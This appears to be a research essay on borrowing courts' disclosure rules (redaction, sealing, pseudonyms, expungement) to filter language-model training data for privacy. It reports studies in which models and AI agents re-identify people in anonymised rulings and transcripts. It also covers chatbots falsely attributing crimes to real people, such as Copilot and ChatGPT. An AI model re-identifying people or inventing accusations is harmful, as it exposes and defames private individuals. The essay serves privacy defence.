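Each way the law withholds information has a rough counterpart in how a corpus is prepared. The pairing below is an interpretation, and no court or earlier paper proposes it as a scheme. In one example from medicine, *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (Landes, Chaise and colleagues, 2025) used MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital notes available only to people who register and complete a training course.

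| Legal instrument | Corpus operation | Nearest current example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-publication | Leave out a source | Bommarito and colleagues exclude Wikipedia, because of its licence |
| Sealing | Drop a document | The makers of *Olmo 3* drop private types of PDF |
| Redaction | Mask a few words or digits | The makers of *The Common Pile v0.1* mask phone numbers |
| Pseudonymisation | Substitute an invented name | The makers of *Common Corpus* invent phone numbers, but not names |
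| Restricted access | Limit who can get the corpus | MIMIC-III requires registration and training |
| Expungement | Delete text that the corpus once properly contained | The *Apertus* team deletes pages from sites that now refuse AI crawlers |

The last of these is unusual, because most corpus builders check a site owner's wishes only when they crawl the site, if at all. The Swiss team ranked web domains by how much text they supplied and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. It then fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the blocked pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the rest. The team kept sites whose file was unavailable.

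As a form of expungement, this protects the wrong person, because the site's owner decides and somebody with an old conviction in a local newspaper's archive has no say. But the example does show that a team can apply a later change of mind to a decade of data with tolerable drawbacks. A list of withdrawn or newly anonymised court rulings could go through the same process.

When a court seals a document, the docket normally shows that something is missing, and the court keeps the original in case a judge later decides to open it. Most corpus filters delete material without leaving a record. Two practices already in use are partial remedies, and together they would give a corpus something like a docket. *The German Commons* publishes a list of its replacement texts, so a later user can find the masked places and treat them differently. Bommarito and colleagues store each document's source,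 licence and digital fingerprint, and link the training text back to the original file.

A filter that copies the courts' use of pseudonyms must choose the replacements carefully. *Common Corpus* favours realistic values over labels because a model that sees only labels may handle real phone numbers badly. This seems reasonable for phone numbers, although an invented number may belong to somebody. Realistic replacements for names attached to crimes could do real harm. If a filter changed "Martin Keller", the invented nurse who stole painkillers, to "Peter Hoffmann", a model might associate the theft with real people called Peter Hoffmann. "Jane Doe" works in court partly because everyone can tell that it is not a real name. A corpus builder who wants to protect people with convictions should use an equally obvious placeholder, such as "Person A".

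### Five passages, two filters

To see how the two approaches differ in practice, consider five invented passages:

- **A forum post:** "Tessa Lund here, born 9 May 1991. My landlord kept my deposit. Advice to tessa@example.com, please."
- **A news report from 2009:** "Martin Keller, a nurse, received a suspended sentence for stealing painkillers from his ward."
- **A judgment:** "The foreman called the claimant a [racial slur] most mornings, and the company knew." The judge spells the word out.
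- **An asylum narrative:** "I am Farid Nazari. My brothers beat me for being gay and have sworn to kill me."
- **A town's website:** "To object to a planning application, ring Joan Petrie, planning officer, on 202-555-0142."

The contact-detail filter in this comparison masks what *The Common Pile v0.1* masks. It also drops the 5 per cent of documents that a classifier scores as most toxic, as the *Apertus* team does. The disclosure filter combines rules from several places. It shortens birth dates and gives asylum seekers pseudonyms, as American rules or practice suggest. It hides private individuals' names in reports of old convictions, which is closer to German law. It keeps quoted slurs and office phone numbers.

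| Passage | Contact-detail filter | Disclosure filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Masks the e-mail address, keeps the birth date | Keeps the e-mail address, shortens the birth date to 1991 |
| News report | No change | Replaces Keller's name with a label |
| Judgment | No change, or drops it if the slur scores high enough | No change |
| Asylum narrative | No change, or drops it if the violence scores high enough | Replaces the name, or drops the text if it comes from a confidential application |
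| Town's website | Masks the phone number | No change |

The two filters don't reliably agree on any of the five. (These passages are meant to bring out the differences. On most web pages, neither filter would find anything to do.)

The forum post is a good argument for using both filters, because each protects a detail that the other leaves in. Developers can follow the court rules and still mask e-mail addresses. The planning officer's number matters less. She wants people to ring it, but she may have changed jobs by the time a model has learned it, so little is lost if the model has to look it up.

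This version of the filter protects Keller only because it follows German law on old convictions. A filter that followed the American court rules would leave his name in, just as the contact-detail filter does.

How a filter should treat Farid Nazari's text depends on where the text came from. If someone leaked his asylum application, the whole document should go. If he wrote the same sentences in a newspaper under his own name, perhaps to draw attention to his case, replacing the name would undo his decision to be identified. Because the words are identical, the filter needs a record of the source. The question *Olmo 3* uses to filter its PDFs would handle both cases well, dropping the application and keeping the newspaper article. It would not help Keller, though, since news reports are meant for the public.

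### What masking costs

Landes and colleagues compared labels with realistic substitutes. MIMIC-III contains about 2.1 million notes on hospital patients, with 11.2 million personal details already replaced by bracketed labels such as "doctor's last name". The researchers kept one copy unchanged and, in another, replaced the labels with plausible names, dates and hospitals, choosing names by how common they were in the United States.

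They then continued the training of four existing models on each copy. All four were from the RoBERTa family. Finally, they trained each of the resulting eight models to find personal details in a separate set of medical records. The scores below are F1 averaged over the types of detail:

| Model | Trained on labels | Trained on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| RoBERTa large | 98.4 | 98.2 |
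| XLM-RoBERTa base | 96.9 | 97.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 97.7 | 98.0 |

Substitutes worked better than labels only for the two XLM-RoBERTa models, which were trained on many languages, although the researchers had expected them to work better for every model. Labels did slightly better for the large RoBERTa model, and the difference for the base model was not statistically significant. On this evidence, the choice between substitutes and labels hardly matters for finding personal details.

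The choice between labels and substitutes matters more for what a model writes. When the researchers hid the name after "Dr." in a note, the large model trained on labels filled the gap with an asterisk, a fragment of those labels, while the one trained on substitutes wrote "Jones". A chatbot trained on millions of labels might likewise put one in the middle of a letter. Labels are also longer, at about 18 characters each compared with 9 for substitutes.

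The researchers couldn't measure how much either method loses compared with leaving the text alone, because they never had the original notes. They also didn't test general abilities such as answering questions.

In the same notes, the labels make up about 6 per cent of the text, but around 70 per cent of the notes contain at least one. A rule that dropped every note with a personal detail would therefore discard most of the collection to remove a small part of it. Dropping whole documents makes sense for the PDFs in *Olmo 3* because only one in twenty is a problem, and because a model would learn little from a bank statement without its private details.

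Leaving out whole kinds of source can reduce a model's performance even more. *The Common Pile v0.1* trained identical small models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens from different corpora. It tested them on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Training text | HellaSwag | MMLU |
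|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 48.2 | 29.1 |
| The Common Pile, filtered | 39.9 | 29.5 |
| KL3M | 29.9 | 26.3 |

The team suggests that its own model did badly on everyday scenes because the collection has few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sport. The model trained on KL3M, which consists largely of government, court and company documents, did even worse. The corpora differ in many other ways, so missing blogs don't explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests a risk in trying to solve the privacy problem by training only on what public bodies choose to publish. Blogs are full of personal details, but models also seem to learn about ordinary life from them, which favours masking parts of blogs over leaving them out.

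### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have trained a general-purpose model on a corpus filtered by disclosure rules. The closest example is the model that Henderson and colleagues trained on the Pile of Law. It did about as well on legal tasks as smaller models trained on narrower legal text. Courts and agencies had applied their disclosure rules to much of its training data, but that data was all legal text, and there was no model trained on an unredacted version to compare it with.

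A proper test would not need much compute by the standards of the field. *FineWeb2* trained each of its 207 trial models on 29 billion tokens. Training two such models on the same web pages, one set filtered for contact details and the other by disclosure rules, would be enough for a first answer. The usual benchmarks would probably show little difference, because both filters change only a small share of the words. It would be more informative to give each model the opening of a page about someone like Keller and see whether it supplies the name.

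## Do rules written for documents still protect people once a model has been trained?

When a court blacks out a name or seals a file, it controls what people can read in that document. This protects someone as long as readers have little other information about the case and the court can still withdraw the text. A language model weakens both conditions, because it may also have been trained on newspaper reports about the same case, and it keeps what it learned from a ruling after the court takes it down.

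### Naming people in anonymised rulings

Deußer and colleagues base their verdict of low risk on *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), a study that Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus carried out with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The three researchers gave language models 7,673 of the court's anonymised rulings from 2019 and allowed each model five guesses per ruling at the hidden person's name. Only the court knew the answers, so it checked the plausible guesses. Only two small models, both trained on legal text, made a correct guess, and they identified a single person.

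The strongest model hardly took part, however. The researchers tried GPT-4 on only 50 of the rulings, and it answered that the person was not in the text. This may have been a refusal, because GPT-4 did well on Wikipedia biographies with the names masked. For 71 per cent of them, at least one of its five guesses contained part of the right name. (The scoring was lenient, since a correct first name was enough, and people with long Wikipedia pages are much better known than most litigants.)

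In a smaller test, the researchers used seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand from newspaper articles. No model could name any of the seven from the ruling alone. When the researchers supplied relevant passages from the articles, GPT-3.5 identified four people and GPT-4 identified five, though each model gave a full name only once. Seven hand-picked cases can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that the models had failed mainly because they lacked the news coverage.

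This kind of identification already harms people without AI. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that over a decade, at least 18 convicted people in Switzerland asked to change their names after careless media coverage led others to identify them.

### When the named version is still online

Charpentier and Lison ran a similar test on 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, in which people had masked the names and other identifying details by hand. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025), they asked a model to pick the right person from a list of 127 candidates. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), they measured how many of the masked details a newer model could restore exactly. Both results depended heavily on what else the model could read:

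| What the model could consult | Right person among its top ten of 127 | Direct identifiers, such as names, restored exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The masked judgment only | 28% | Not tested |
| Legal summaries and other background | 31–33% | 5–8% |
| The original judgment as well | 57–61% | 67–82% |

Picking ten names at random would succeed 8 per cent of the time, so even the masked judgments contained some clues to the names. Adding general background helped little, even though it included articles that another model had written about the cases in the test.

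The last row, where the attacker has the original and doesn't need to guess, is close to the situation of a developer who masks names in American or Strasbourg judgments, because the court's own version stays online with the names in it. Masking the copy in the corpus makes it harder for a model to memorise the name, but a model that can search the web may find the original. A German ruling is safer in this respect because the court doesn't publish a version with the names.

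### What human readers managed

German researchers have tested whether people, rather than models, can identify the parties in anonymised judgments. *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) describes an experiment in which six people tried to do this for ten district-court judgments, with 35 minutes for each. Evert's team had chosen judgments with a lot of revealing detail. The participants identified an insurance company and a city, but no private individuals. They also made many false matches, such as a press report of a similar accident exactly a month away from the real one.

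Judgments from higher courts were less secure. Evert's team thoroughly anonymised 17 rulings from more prominent cases, but a few could still be de-anonymised, mostly because the press had covered the cases.

Evert also summarises a 2023 experiment by Deuber, Keuchen and Christin, in which 54 law students attacked 50 published German decisions. Every method of hiding a detail failed at least some of the time. Initials did particularly badly and were almost four times as likely as complete omissions to appear among the details the students recovered. Some German courts, however, have ruled that initials protect people well enough. The experiment supports the American proposal to replace children's initials with pseudonyms and counts against the Austrian practice of leaving initials in.

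### Stronger models with a search engine

Nobody appears to have repeated the Swiss test with current models, but two studies from 2026 show how much the models have improved on other kinds of text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that linked pseudonymous online profiles to other accounts or to real people. When set so that 90 per cent of its proposed matches were correct, the system found up to 68 per cent of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none.

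*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 set-ups of AI agents on anonymised interview transcripts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, named the speaker in 15 to 28 per cent of the transcripts without searching the web. Masking names and similar details did not help much, as at least one agent still named the speaker in 85 per cent of a sample of masked transcripts.

Wen and Li also told agents to respect privacy. Some agents then named nobody, but their searches had still found the right person for up to 62 per cent of the transcripts. The lack of an answer from GPT-4 about the Swiss rulings is therefore weak evidence that it could not have given one.

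These figures probably overstate the danger to an ordinary litigant. People who give interviews about their work or post on forums leave a lot about themselves online, whereas a tenant in a dispute over a deposit may leave nothing that matches the ruling. The low estimate of risk still seems reasonable for obscure cases where the court was careful, but it is much less reassuring for cases that reached the newspapers.

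For a developer trying to keep people in redacted rulings anonymous, the news archive matters more than the court's database. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to the risks for companies and public authorities, warns that a model is especially likely to identify someone in a redacted ruling if its training data included news articles that mention the same places. If one of those articles names the defendant, the model can link the name to the ruling. Redacting the ruling further would remove facts that lawyers need, so it makes more sense to mask private individuals' names in the news report.

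### Names that slip through

A filter that masks names will miss some. Evert's group at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg has built one of the better tested filters for German judgments. According to the project's final report, *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, a model trained on district-court judgments found 99.3 per cent of high-risk passages, such as names and addresses, in judgments from those courts, but only 95.8 per cent in rulings from higher courts. Further training on the higher-court rulings raised the rate above 99 per cent in ten of eleven areas of law. The exception was intellectual property, where the model had trouble with song titles and authors' names.

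Even a filter that catches 99 per cent of high-risk passages leaves many documents exposed. If a judgment has 20 such passages and the filter misses each one independently, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the filter catches 95.8 per cent, the chance rises to about 58 per cent.

In practice, the misses are not independent. In heise online's interview *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, Evert gives the example of a witness called Wiese, which is also the German word for meadow. The system didn't recognise it as a name and left it in throughout the judgment. People make a different kind of mistake, catching a name nine times and missing it the tenth. Evert thinks a well-tested system is safer than a person. She may be right when people are reading the judgment, but missing a name throughout is worse for training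 data because repetition makes the name easier for a model to memorise.

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) measured that effect in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. They fine-tuned (further trained) versions of GPT-2 on Strasbourg judgments. They then had each version generate about four million tokens and searched the output for personal details from the judgments. A detail that occurred twice as often in the training text leaked about twice as often. The largest model they measured this way reproduced 23 per cent of all the details, and the smallest 9 per cent.

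Those figures are for unscrubbed judgments. Lukas and colleagues argue that scrubbing reduces leakage without preventing it, citing a tool that found 97 per cent of the names in medical records but only 80 per cent of the care unit numbers. As a rough guide, if a filter missed 3 per cent of the names and the model reproduced 23 per cent of those, about 0.7 per cent of the original names would leak. The share could be higher if the missed names occurred often.

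They also tested differential privacy, a method of training that adds noise so that no single record can influence the model much. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, then for any set of outcomes O:

P(training on D gives an outcome in O) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives an outcome in O) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. Lukas and colleagues set ε to 8, and since e⁸ is nearly 3,000, the formal guarantee was weak. In practice the protection was much better, and the models reproduced only about 3 per cent of the details. But the guarantee covers one record at a time, and a litigant may appear in a trial ruling, an appeal and dozens of filings. Both scrubbing and differential privacy also made the models somewhat worse at predicting text.

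### Deleting one person's details can expose another's

A developer who finds that a model is leaking someone's e-mail address might delete the address from the data and retrain the model. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They fine-tuned models on text in which each address appeared only once, gave them 25,000 prompts and collected the addresses that came out. Then they deleted those addresses from the text, trained again from the same starting point and repeated the prompts.

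The deleted addresses were gone, but the new model produced other people's addresses that the first one had not. The same prompts stopped yielding new addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. To check whether the new addresses appeared by chance, the researchers also retrained the model several times without deleting anything. These models exposed fewer new addresses than the ones trained after a deletion. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect to the original deletion.

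The newly exposed addresses were already close to leaking from the original model, since they were more predictable to it than the addresses that never leaked. Disclosure rules have no reason to address this effect, because redacting one litigant's name in a court record doesn't make another litigant's name easier to read. But a developer who honours a removal request has reason to test whether the new model reveals other people's details.

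Adding data had a larger effect. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of addresses in the training text, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. Some of the increase came from addresses that were already in the text. The number extracted from the first tenth of the addresses rose about 7.5-fold once the training text included the other nine tenths.

A model could also produce an e-mail address long after seeing it in training. In 177 cases, later training on similar text caused a model to produce an address that it had not produced before, and removing the overlapping text prevented this in all but ten. A developer could therefore test a model, find no leak and release it, but a law firm that then fine-tuned it on its own files might cause it to produce an address from the original training data. These experiments used fairly small models and tested only e-mail addresses,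 so the effects may differ in size for court records, although one of the two training collections was the Pile of Law.

### When a court seals the record later

Courts can withdraw a document years after publishing it, and expungement depends on their doing so. The Pile of Law's maintainers remove a document once its original publisher has removed it. If the publisher refuses to remove something especially harmful, Henderson and colleagues promise to consider removing it case by case.

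It helps to go to the original publisher first, because the publisher can check whether a court sealed the record, and a correction there helps everyone who copies the text afterwards. The law may also leave people little choice but to start there. heise online's *Anonymization error* reports on a person who sued Openjur, a free German database, for republishing a judgment that the court had failed to anonymise. The Hamburg Regional Court held that such databases are not liable, at least when they publish for journalistic purposes. A company that trains models would have a harder time claiming that purpose, and Radulescu had difficulty claiming it in Canada.

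The weakness of Henderson and colleagues' procedure is its limited reach. Suppose a state court expunges a woman's drug conviction in 2027, and the Pile of Law contains the ruling on her appeal. If she knows about the collection, she can get the ruling removed from CourtListener and then from the collection. But people who downloaded the collection in 2022 still have the ruling. The procedure does not mention models, but those trained on the collection also still have the ruling, in a sense, including the one that Henderson and colleagues trained and released for anyone to download.

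A removal request can also draw attention to the person it is meant to protect. Henderson and colleagues take requests through the community page of the site that hosts the data, where other users can read them. A list of newly sealed rulings would help developers, but it would help someone looking for secrets just as much. Such a list should therefore identify each document only by a digital fingerprint. Developers could match the fingerprint against their own files, but it wouldn't reveal the text to anyone who doesn't already have it.

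### What unlearning can do

The surest way to remove a document's influence from a model is to delete it from the data and retrain from scratch, which researchers call exact unlearning. Doing this for every request is too expensive, so Borkar and colleagues expect developers to handle requests in batches. For a large model, people who make requests would probably have to wait for the next version. The woman with the expunged conviction would be protected from then on, as long as the developer kept her request on file and applied it to every new crawl.

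Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining. It adjusts the weights of an existing model so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the document. It is harder to verify, because a model that no longer gives the name in answer to one question may still give it in answer to another. Borkar and colleagues also point to earlier work in which unlearning some records made it easier to tell whether others had been in the training data. They did not test approximate methods themselves, so it is unclear whether these methods expose other people's details as retraining did.

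A developer can also block certain answers without changing the model, much as a court restricts access to a file it keeps. This is quick, and it may be the best immediate response to a sealing order for a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers. But it doesn't affect downloaded models, and none of these methods helps if the model can look up an old copy of the ruling on the web.

Unlike a court, a developer can act quickly or thoroughly but seldom both. Filtering before training is therefore more valuable than filtering a website, where a mistake takes minutes to correct. A developer has a reason to mask a private person's conviction while it is still lawfully public, because they won't be able to withdraw it from the model on the day it expires.

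### Crimes attached to the wrong person

Disclosure rules deal with true information that might hurt someone, but a model can also invent harmful claims. In 2024 Microsoft's chatbot Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had spent years reporting on trials, as the perpetrator of crimes he had written about. ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his children. There was no court document to seal or correct in either case, because no court had made these claims.

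Filtering out the names of accused people would help with one version of this problem, in which a model's output attributes the offense to someone who merely shares the offender's name.

The same filter might have made things worse for Bernklau. German newspapers often shorten or omit a defendant's name, so the reporter's may be the only full name on the page. A model that learns which names appear near which crimes could easily connect the reporter with the crime, and removing the few defendants' names that were printed would strengthen that connection. Anonymised rulings carry a similar risk for judges, lawyers and expert witnesses. Replacing the defendant's name with a consistent label such as "Person A" should help, because the text would still show that someone else committed the crime. Removing bylines from crime reports would also help, with little downside.

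The training data may have contained nothing to filter out in Holmen's case. A model can produce a false murder story from just a name and the general pattern of crime stories, which it can learn from novels. A model trained on few texts that mention private people's names alongside crimes might be less likely to link the two, but this is a guess.

Filters can also mislead by masking a person's name in some documents but not in others. Suppose a local paper reports a teacher's arrest and, a year later, her acquittal. If the filter masks her name in the second article but misses it in the first, the model learns only that the police arrested her. A court file would normally keep the charge and the verdict together. A developer can approximate this by grouping documents that mention the same person before filtering, then masking the name in all of them or in none.

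A model that tries to identify an anonymised person can also name the wrong one. At the setting Lermen and colleagues report, one in ten proposed matches was wrong. If someone used a system with that error rate to name 1,000 anonymised defendants, about 100 innocent people would be linked to somebody else's crime. They would find the mistake harder to prove because the court had removed the real defendant's name from the published ruling.

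## Why should a rule made for courts guide someone who trains a model?

Lawyers have to shorten birth dates in federal court filings because a court rule requires it. The rule places no duty on a company that trains a chatbot, so anyone who wants developers to follow it has to explain why they should. Henderson and colleagues put their answer briefly: "there is no need to reinvent law." Written out as premises and a conclusion, their argument is roughly this:

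1. Anyone who assembles a training corpus has to draw lines about private and offensive text. Keeping everything is one way of drawing them.
2. Courts, agencies and legislatures have already drawn such lines in public, with the authority to do so.
3. People with opposing interests have challenged those lines in real disputes, which has exposed some of the mistakes.
4. The legal lines are therefore a better default than a developer's private judgement.

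The first premise is hard to deny, and mistakes in either direction can do harm. Henderson and colleagues point to the US Census Bureau, whose method of protecting privacy led to errors when officials redrew congressional districts.

The second premise is true of court records, but the committee that wrote the redaction rules had no authority over web pages and wasn't thinking about them. A developer who borrows the rules benefits from the committee's reasoning but can't claim its authority for applying them to web pages.

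The conclusion only compares legal rules with private judgement. If a legislature debated and passed a law about training data, that law would be a better guide than either. Borrowing rules from the courts makes most sense as a stopgap until such a law exists.

### Law-following AI

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, had been developing the idea of law-following AI, meaning systems designed to obey legal rules when they act. In a 2022 commentary, *Pile of Law and Law-Following AI*, he took the Stanford group's experiments with pseudonyms as encouraging evidence that such systems are feasible, because the results seemed to support his expectation that models trained on legal data would behave better by legal standards.

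O'Keefe called the result "a very weak form of legal rule-learning", because the models had picked up trends in legal text without analysing what the law required. A full system would have to take in the facts and the law, work out the legal consequences of an action, and restrain an AI agent accordingly.

Even the weak form is doubtful, since the legal model may have learned little more than that "Jane Doe" is a common phrase in court opinions. Predicting judges is also different from following the law, because a model that predicted them perfectly would repeat their mistakes. A model that could follow every disclosure rule would make it practical to borrow those rules, but developers would still need a reason to borrow them.

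### Outcomes, factors and procedure

Whether the borrowing is justified depends on what the developer takes. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Outcomes** are the results that courts reach. A child appears as initials, an account number shrinks to four digits, and an adult plaintiff keeps her full name.
- **Factors** are the things a judge weighs, such as how sensitive the facts are, whether the person is in danger, and how much the public needs to know who is involved.
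- **Procedure** is the way courts reach and correct decisions. People get notice of the rules and a chance to object, judges give reasons, and a higher court can overrule them.

The Stanford proposal mostly borrows outcomes and factors from legal disclosure rules. But premises 2 and 3 depend on court procedure, which is much harder to reproduce in a company's data pipeline.

Outcomes are enough where nearly everyone agrees. But the volunteers in Brynjólfsson and colleagues' study were divided over contextual details, and for those a developer needs the factors and a procedure for settling disagreements about the factors.

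### Courts name people so that the public can check judges

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that courts should be open because publicity "keeps the judge himself while trying under trial." In *Don't cut off digital access to public information*, Kirtley (2025), a professor of media law, likewise defends online court records as a way for people to see what the judicial system is doing. A company that trains a chatbot to write e-mails isn't checking on judges, so it can't use this argument to justify keeping a litigant's name in its training data.

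The reason may be weaker than it looks even in court. Bailey and Burkell, in *Revisiting the Open Court Principle in an Era of Online Publication*, an article they first presented in 2015, support open courts but doubt that openness requires personal information about parties and witnesses. They examined five arguments for making it public. The last column below applies the same arguments to a training corpus:

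| Argument for naming people | Bailey and Burkell's response | Does it justify names in a corpus? |
|---|---|---|
| Readers can spot a judge who is related to a party | Conflict-of-interest rules already deal with this | Hardly, since a reader would need to check the record itself |
| Other witnesses may come forward | This can happen only in very specific circumstances | No, since most of the cases are long over |
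| Witnesses lie less if the public knows who they are | They already testify in front of the court, and there is no evidence that later publicity adds anything | No |
| People who use the courts owe the public some openness | Many people are in court against their will | No, since they owe a developer nothing |
| Publicity teaches people about social problems | Litigants shouldn't have to bear the cost of that | No, since the story is just as instructive without the name |

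They also point out that Canadian hospitals and schools answer to the public without opening individual patients' or pupils' files.

Reporters who use language models to hold judges to account need an accurate record. A model that searches the court's database will serve them better than one that retained only part of the record from training, so their work is a weak reason to keep names in the training data.

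The objection therefore holds for a court's decision to leave a private person's name in, but not for decisions to take information out. Courts shorten account numbers because thieves could use them, and a thief could equally use a number from a chatbot.

The objection also affects the factors judges weigh, because the public's interest in knowing who is suing matters much less in a training corpus. A developer who copies judges' decisions about pseudonyms will therefore keep too many names. Applying the factors directly lets the developer give that interest less weight.

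### Moving a record can itself violate privacy

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives reason to doubt that a rule made for courts should guide someone who trains a model. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of each social setting. For example, many people wouldn't mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company (*Privacy*, in Bit by Bit).

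The theory describes a flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared. Changing any of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. When a court publishes a disability ruling, it sends a claimant's medical history to the public so that people can see how judges apply the law. If a developer trains on the ruling, the claimant and her illness stay the same, but the sender is now a company and the recipient is anyone who uses its chatbot, for whatever purpose. A word-for-word copy of a lawful record can therefore violate her privacy.

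Nissenbaum has applied this kind of analysis to court records herself, in *Information Flows in Online Court Records* (2013), a talk with Sophie Hood.

In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) use the theory to criticise work on language models, and they warn against treating statutes as privacy norms at all. They observe that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal but could still violate the stranger's privacy.

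*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) is stricter, concluding that developers should train only on text that people meant for the public. Publicly accessible text doesn't always qualify. For example, one person posted their name, address and phone number as contact information on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and other researchers later extracted these details from a language model.

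Brown and colleagues also doubt that filters can solve the problem. They imagine Alice telling Bob about her divorce, and Bob telling Charlie. If a filter removes all of Alice's messages, Bob's message to Charlie still reveals the divorce. Alice also cannot consent or refuse on behalf of everyone who knows about it.

Their standard is hard to apply to court records because it isn't clear whose intention counts. The judge meant the disability ruling for the public, but the claimant may never have wanted strangers to read about her illness. Nearly every published ruling qualifies if the author's intention counts, but very few do if the subject's does. Brown and colleagues count subpoenaed e-mails as accessible but not meant for the public, which suggests that the subject's intention matters. They also admit that it is difficult to separate out text meant for public use. Legal restrictions would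 help, because a rule that lets outsiders read a file only at the courthouse is good evidence of the audience the court had in mind.

The theory itself allows another reply, because a flow that breaks an established norm isn't automatically wrong. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu explain that the next step is to ask who gains and who loses, how the flow affects wider values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Henderson and colleagues make a similar argument. They concede that their collection may make information about vulnerable groups easier to reach, but say that harm isn't obvious given the benefits of better access to the law.

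That claim is hasty, because the people who benefit are different from the people who bear the risks. A model trained on disability rulings could help a new claimant understand how judges treat her condition, while the people in the old rulings gain nothing and might have private details exposed. Masking their names would preserve most of the benefit, so under the second step, masked rulings are a better choice than unmasked rulings or no rulings at all.

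A company that assesses its own product this way is judging its own case, and the list of relevant values is so long that the company could justify almost anything. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that agreement on norms may require deliberation among academics, government and industry. That is quite close to premise 2. They reject statutes as a substitute for privacy norms, but they want a public process for finding those norms.

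Some defenders of open records reject the contextual approach. *Electronic Court Record Access* (2014) calls contextual privacy a "looming interloper" and defends neutrality, the principle that access shouldn't depend on who wants a record or why. Neutrality is valuable in a public office because an official who can ask about motives can turn away critics. But it doesn't oblige a developer to train on anything, since everyone can still get an omitted ruling from the court.

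So a court's permission to publish information doesn't permit training on it. How much information a developer may keep in the training data also depends on the product. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers used to build each system for a specific application and could choose privacy protections to suit it. The paper is about what users type into chatbots, but training raises the same difficulty because the maker of a general-purpose model can't know who will receive the information.

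### People have to ask for protection

In Canada, a person who wants a pseudonym in court has to prove that it is necessary, and courts often notify the media, who may oppose the request. Bailey and Burkell describe a teenage girl who wanted to sue over sexualised bullying on Facebook without giving her name. The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal suggested that publicity might benefit her because people would praise her courage. She won the right to a pseudonym only at the Supreme Court of Canada in 2012, two years after the first court's ruling.

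Few people can pursue a request that far. Businesses often can, and the lawyers quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy complain that courts have sealed commercial disputes because the companies preferred to keep troublesome facts quiet. With so many documents, the burden on individuals may be hard to avoid. *Privacy and Court Records* summarizes Ardia as saying that balancing transparency and privacy requires moving responsibility from court staff to litigants.

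This distorts the examples a model would learn from. If two women face the same death threats but only one knows she can ask for a pseudonym, a model trained on both cases would treat the other woman as someone who didn't need protection.

There is no judge to ask about a web page, but a filter can act without a request. A developer who borrows the courts' factor of physical danger, rather than the outcomes of their cases, could treat people more equally than the courts do. The filter can then protect both women, and also someone who describes the same threat on a forum.

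Developers who use a filter still decide millions of cases without a hearing. No one speaks for the people in the text, most of whom will never know they are in the corpus. Developers can reproduce some of a court's procedure by publishing their rules, recording the reason for each kind of removal, and letting an outside reviewer overrule them.

Henderson and colleagues suggest removal requests as a "stopgap", but these again favour people who know to ask. A developer could reduce the unfairness by treating a successful request as a precedent. If an asylum seeker shows that the filter missed her name because she called herself a "claimant", the developer should remove her name, correct the filter and run it again on everyone's text.

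### The law itself may be unjust

American courts enforced slavery and segregation, and Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that some opinions in their collection rely on precedents from those times. They also cite evidence of implicit bias among judges. *Using Court Documents as Data*, a 2025 article in the Law & Society Review, adds that court documents make structural inequities look normal and "just" because the documents come from the state.

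This is a serious objection to treating court opinions as a model of good speech, but a much weaker one to copying a rule about account numbers. A developer can shorten the numbers without endorsing anything else the courts have done.

Decisions about anonymity are more vulnerable. According to Bailey and Burkell, Canadian courts have refused pseudonyms to adult entertainers and to some plaintiffs who sued over sexual assault. A model trained on such cases could learn that an adult entertainer's legal name needs little protection, even though she may have more reason than most people to fear stalkers. It would apply that lesson to far more people than any judge does. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which examines how AI systems should relate to the law in general, warns that these systems may magnify existing legal biases as well as reflect them.

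*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that leaving out the unjust rules also carries dangers. If AI systems choose which laws to follow, they could undermine the equal application of the law and eventually the rule of law.

That warning has less force here because court rules that allow a name to be public don't require a developer to repeat it. A developer can mask the entertainer's name without breaking those rules. Keeping names that courts would hide, such as children's names, needs a much stronger justification. But masking more than the courts do is still a problem when it hides misconduct by officials.

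*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* mentions international human rights as one possible standard where domestic law is unjust. Human rights treaties protect both privacy and free expression, so they can rule out extremes, such as publishing the names of asylum seekers in danger. But the treaties are unlikely to settle whether a corpus should name a nurse who was convicted of a crime 15 years ago.

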